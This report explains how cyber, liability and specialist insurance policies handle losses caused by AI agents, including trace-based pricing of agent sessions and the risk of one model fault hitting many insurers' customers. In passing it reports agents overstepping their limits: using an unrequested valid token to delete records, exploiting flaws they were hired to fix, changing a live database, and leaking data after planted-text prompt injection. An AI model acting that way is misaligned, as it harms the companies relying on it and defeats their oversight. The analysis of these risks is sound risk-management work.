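A cyber policy can pay for investigation, recovery, business interruption and legal costs, but only after an event defined in the policy, called the trigger. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reports that most policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorized access. An agent with valid credentials can cause the same costs without such an event.

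Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Its initial access was authorized, so the company and its insurer could disagree about whether any later access was unauthorized. PocketOS could have had the same dispute, because the agent used a valid token that nobody had asked it to use.

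The victim of somebody else's agent is in a better position. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorized access whether a person or a program is responsible. A company like Hugging Face could therefore claim on its own policy. The agent's operator may find it harder to claim for the damage the agent caused. Its cyber policy may pay only if it covers "system failure" and the incident meets the policy's definition of that term. Its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work, generally pays only if someone claims that the operator did something wrong.

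The table applies these rules to five events. The answers are approximate because they depend on each policy's wording.

| Event | Policy that might pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's agent breaks into the company | Cyber | Whether a state was behind it, since many policies exclude state-backed attacks |
| Planted text makes the company's agent leak data | Cyber | Whether planted text amounts to unauthorized access |
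| The company's agent deletes the company's own records | Cyber with system-failure cover, or a specialist AI policy | Whether any system failed |
| The company's agent gives a client harmful advice | Errors and omissions | Whether the company did something wrong |
| The company's agent breaks into another business | Errors and omissions, or cyber with system-failure cover | Whether the company did something wrong, or its own system failed |

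The third row is the loss the example company has been estimating, and it is one of the hardest to place.

### What insurers had changed by late 2026

Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their wording applies to AI, not excluding it. QBE told Reuters that its cyber policy still covers losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. It is unclear whether that includes a deletion made with valid credentials, which may not be a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover, and in November it presented AI-specific additions to its cyber policy, according to AssCompact's *Beazley erweitert Cyberversicherung* (2026). Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA expected that insurers would have to keep reviewing their language. Some insurers were also discussing exclusions for agents that work as designed but make a costly decision.

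Since January 2026, by contrast, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion, CG 40 47, to general-liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and advertising claims. It removes coverage for such claims when they arise from generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, so it doesn't distinguish agents from chatbots. It could matter a great deal if an agent's mistake injures somebody, but it matters less for deleted records because standard general-liability forms don't treat electronic data as tangible property.

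Sources disagree about how far AI exclusions have spread. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) states that most large insurers have adopted the standard wording or something broader. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists filings by a handful of named insurers and treats an industry-wide exclusion as a market expectation. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if insurers covered it.

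Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found public positions from insurers on 461 combinations, of which 53% were claimed as covered, 28% were unclear and 20% were excluded. They relied on public materials, including marketing pages, and call the 53% an upper bound. The count also gives a product with ten customers the same weight as an exclusion attached to thousands of policies, so it doesn't contradict Kenneally.

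#### Added cover and its limits

Many insurers sell endorsements (additions to an existing policy), but one with "AI" in its name may not cover an agent's mistakes. AXA XL (2024) offered one for companies that build their own generative AI. It covers poisoned training data, use of material without permission, and liability under the EU AI Act. Coalition extended its policies to cover an "AI security event", but only if the AI causes a failure of computer security. BOXX Insurance's (2026) endorsement covers security failures and fraud by deception, including deepfakes. None of these descriptions clearly includes an agent that deletes records it had permission to delete.

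The limit on AI claims can also be low. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On the example company's curve of loss sizes, a policy with a $500,000 cap would pay less than half of the average loss, even if it had no deductible and the cap applied to each loss separately. The unpaid part comes from the rare large losses, which are the main reason to buy insurance.

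Specialist policies cover agent losses more directly. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) launched a package that includes a separate AI policy, which covers losses from an agent's actions when no cyber event has occurred. That policy has limits of $25 million or more, and the two insurers have agreed in advance how to divide a loss that involves both AI and a cyber event. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to smaller US businesses from 1 January 2027. The policy covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It can also pay for misdirected transactions and runaway bills for AI use.

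The highest published limit for a specialist policy is $50 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls current products expensive, scarce and often narrow. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells the $50 million policy, so he is partly criticizing his own employer's market.

Insurers are also starting to separate agents that people supervise from those that act with little oversight. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that insurers ask applicants who is responsible for each agent, what limits its access, and how the company finds unapproved tools. The example company could answer most of these questions from its inventory.

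#### One loss or two

A buyer should also check how a policy counts losses, because deductibles and limits often apply to each loss. The example company's agent deleted records on two nights. Suppose a similar fault caused equal losses on two nights, and the policy had a $50,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit for each loss.

| Loss each night | Payment if the policy counts one loss | Payment if it counts two |
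|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

When related losses are small, the insured company benefits from counting them as one, because it pays the deductible only once. If they are large, it may recover more by counting them separately, because the policy limit then applies to each loss. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks counted as one event or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that AI policies state what links losses into a single event, such as one bad dataset.

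### Pricing one session at a time

An insurer normally groups similar customers and averages their past claims. There are no agent claims to average, so Xu and colleagues propose trace-economic underwriting, which prices one customer, one task and one trace at a time.

Their method first scores each action in the trace. It then combines the average score with the average of the highest scores, so that one dangerous step still counts among fifty harmless ones. The result gives the probability of a claim. The insurer's expected payment for the session is:

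L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the session leads to a claim | 0.02 |
| v | How well the evidence ties the loss to the agent, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| ρ | Share of the insured loss that the customer keeps | 0.1 |
| S | Size of the loss if one occurs | $300,000 |
| D | Deductible, which the customer pays first | $50,000 |
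| C | Limit on the insured loss | $200,000 |
| E | Average over all possible loss sizes | Only one size here |
| L | Insurer's expected payment | $2,880 |

Subtracting the deductible from the loss leaves $250,000. If the loss were smaller than the deductible, "max" would set the result to zero. "Min" caps the $250,000 at the $200,000 limit. The customer bears 10% of that, leaving $180,000, and the discount for imperfect evidence reduces it to $144,000. A 2% chance of paying $144,000 gives an expected payment of $2,880.

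The formula needs the average, E, because losses vary in size. The example company's average loss is about $533,000. Applying the deductible and limit to that average gives $200,000, as before. But many of the company's losses would be too small to reach the limit, and some wouldn't exceed the deductible. Averaging the payments over the whole curve gives about $120,000, which lowers L to about $1,730. An insurer that used only the average loss would overstate its expected payment by two-thirds.

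L can be low even when a session is unsafe. If poor logs reduced v from 0.8 to 0.4, L would fall to $1,440, although the agent would be just as likely to cause damage. The insurer would expect to pay less because the customer would find it harder to prove its claim.

The premium is higher than the expected loss because Xu and colleagues add a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR95). In their worked example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten actions are searches, reads, tests or checks that score zero. The estimated chance of failure rises from 5.9% to 22.6% when the agent changes the database. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

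Few companies would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one session. The score is more useful for stopping the agent just before the database change and asking someone to approve the change.

### Tests without real claims

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 sessions. When every customer of the same AI product was charged one price, that price differed from the correct expected loss by an average of $17,700 per session. Pricing by customer, task and trace reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per session, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for everyone else.

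The simulation probably makes traces look more informative than they are. It generated both the trace and the correct loss for each session from the same hidden chance of failure, so the trace score ranked sessions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95 with that hidden chance. When Xu and colleagues tested the score on 5,000 real coding sessions, it ranked a failed session as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far from perfect. An insurer therefore shouldn't expect an error as low as $569 on real customers.

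In the second test, on 1,000 real coding traces, selective review reduced CVaR95 by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool left CVaR95 at $5,018 and intervened in 25.7% of sessions, compared with 18.8% for selective review. The effect of the reviews, like the dollar losses, was calculated with a formula. More accurate premiums alone didn't reduce the losses, because premiums only change who pays for them.

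In the third test, a second expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 traces and accepted 295 unchanged. The labels included each session's level of risk and whether a review was worthwhile. The expert could see the suggestions, which made agreement more likely. The expert found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say this audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

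The results can help an insurer compare pricing rules, but without real claims they can't show whether $2,880 is the right charge for a session. Even with better information about risk, the simulated insurer wasn't safe. With a moderate extra charge for bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and costs in only 24% of simulated periods. A much higher charge raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought cover.

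Insurers have priced new risks with little data before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that early nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in roughly 400 years of reactor operation. A government report from the time estimated one in 20,000 years, but a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants, and the equivalent for agents would be regular testing of each customer's system. Insurers can't solve the problem just by waiting for more claims, because a company may replace its agent's model several times in one policy year, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

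### When one fault reaches every customer

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Some customers have a bad year, most don't, and the average claim becomes more predictable as the insurer adds customers. A fault in a model they all use breaks this pattern because it can cause losses for all of them at once.

Xu and colleagues show how much of the risk remains. Let q be the chance of a shared fault in a year, μ₀ the average claim per customer in an ordinary year, and μ₁ the average claim in a year with the fault. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim, a measure of how widely it swings from year to year, approaches:

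q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more of them can't reduce this part of the risk.

Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and raises the average claim from $10,000 to $210,000. The variance of the average claim is then 0.01 × 0.99 × $200,000², so its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies from year to year, is about $19,900. Suppose also that ordinary luck gives each customer's own claims a standard deviation of $100,000.

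| Customers | Standard deviation of the average claim, independent losses | With a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $22,300 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $19,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $19,900 |

Without the shared fault, an insurer with 10,000 customers could charge each of them $15,000 a year and almost always make money. If the fault is possible, $15,000 is still more than the long-run average of $12,000 in claims per customer per year, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer would collect $150 million and owe about $2.1 billion. Signing up more customers would increase both amounts and leave the 1% chance of ruin unchanged.

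Spreading customers across different models reduces the swings. If a third of customers used each of three models, and the models failed independently, the swings would settle at about $11,500 instead of $19,900. In practice, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and some weaknesses, such as a flaw in a common way of connecting agents to tools, affect many models at once.

Not every agent loss carries this risk. The example company's deletion required both a careless agent and a blank email field, and other customers of the same model wouldn't all have a blank field on the same night. A faulty model update or a widely copied prompt injection is more likely to hit many companies together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that many developers keep a second provider as a backup and that providers fix flaws quickly. By July 2026, failures of this kind had been limited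 to demonstrations and short-lived problems, without catastrophic losses.

Attackers can also cause correlated losses among companies that run no agents. Artzt and deVadoss describe an attack in which, according to the security company Sysdig, an agent carried out more than 600 actions by itself and destroyed a production database. The agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix and through credentials nobody had changed. Many other companies have the same weaknesses, and an attacker could cheaply repeat the attack against them.

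Insurers have mostly responded with low coverage limits and exclusions for failures at model providers. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers. An exclusion for model failures may be hard to apply. After the example company's deletion, an insurer could blame the model for matching customers by phone number, while the company could blame the access change that hid the email addresses. Without a full trace, neither could show what the agent had read before it chose to match by phone number.

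Insurers are further ahead in modelling the risk from other shared suppliers. In December 2026, Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re extended their joint model of extreme malware attacks to include companies that lose business because a supplier has failed, according to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken*. They are making the results freely available, and other insurers can enter their own assumptions. A similar model for AI would need data on which companies depend on which AI models, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reported in July that nobody was systematically tracking these dependencies.
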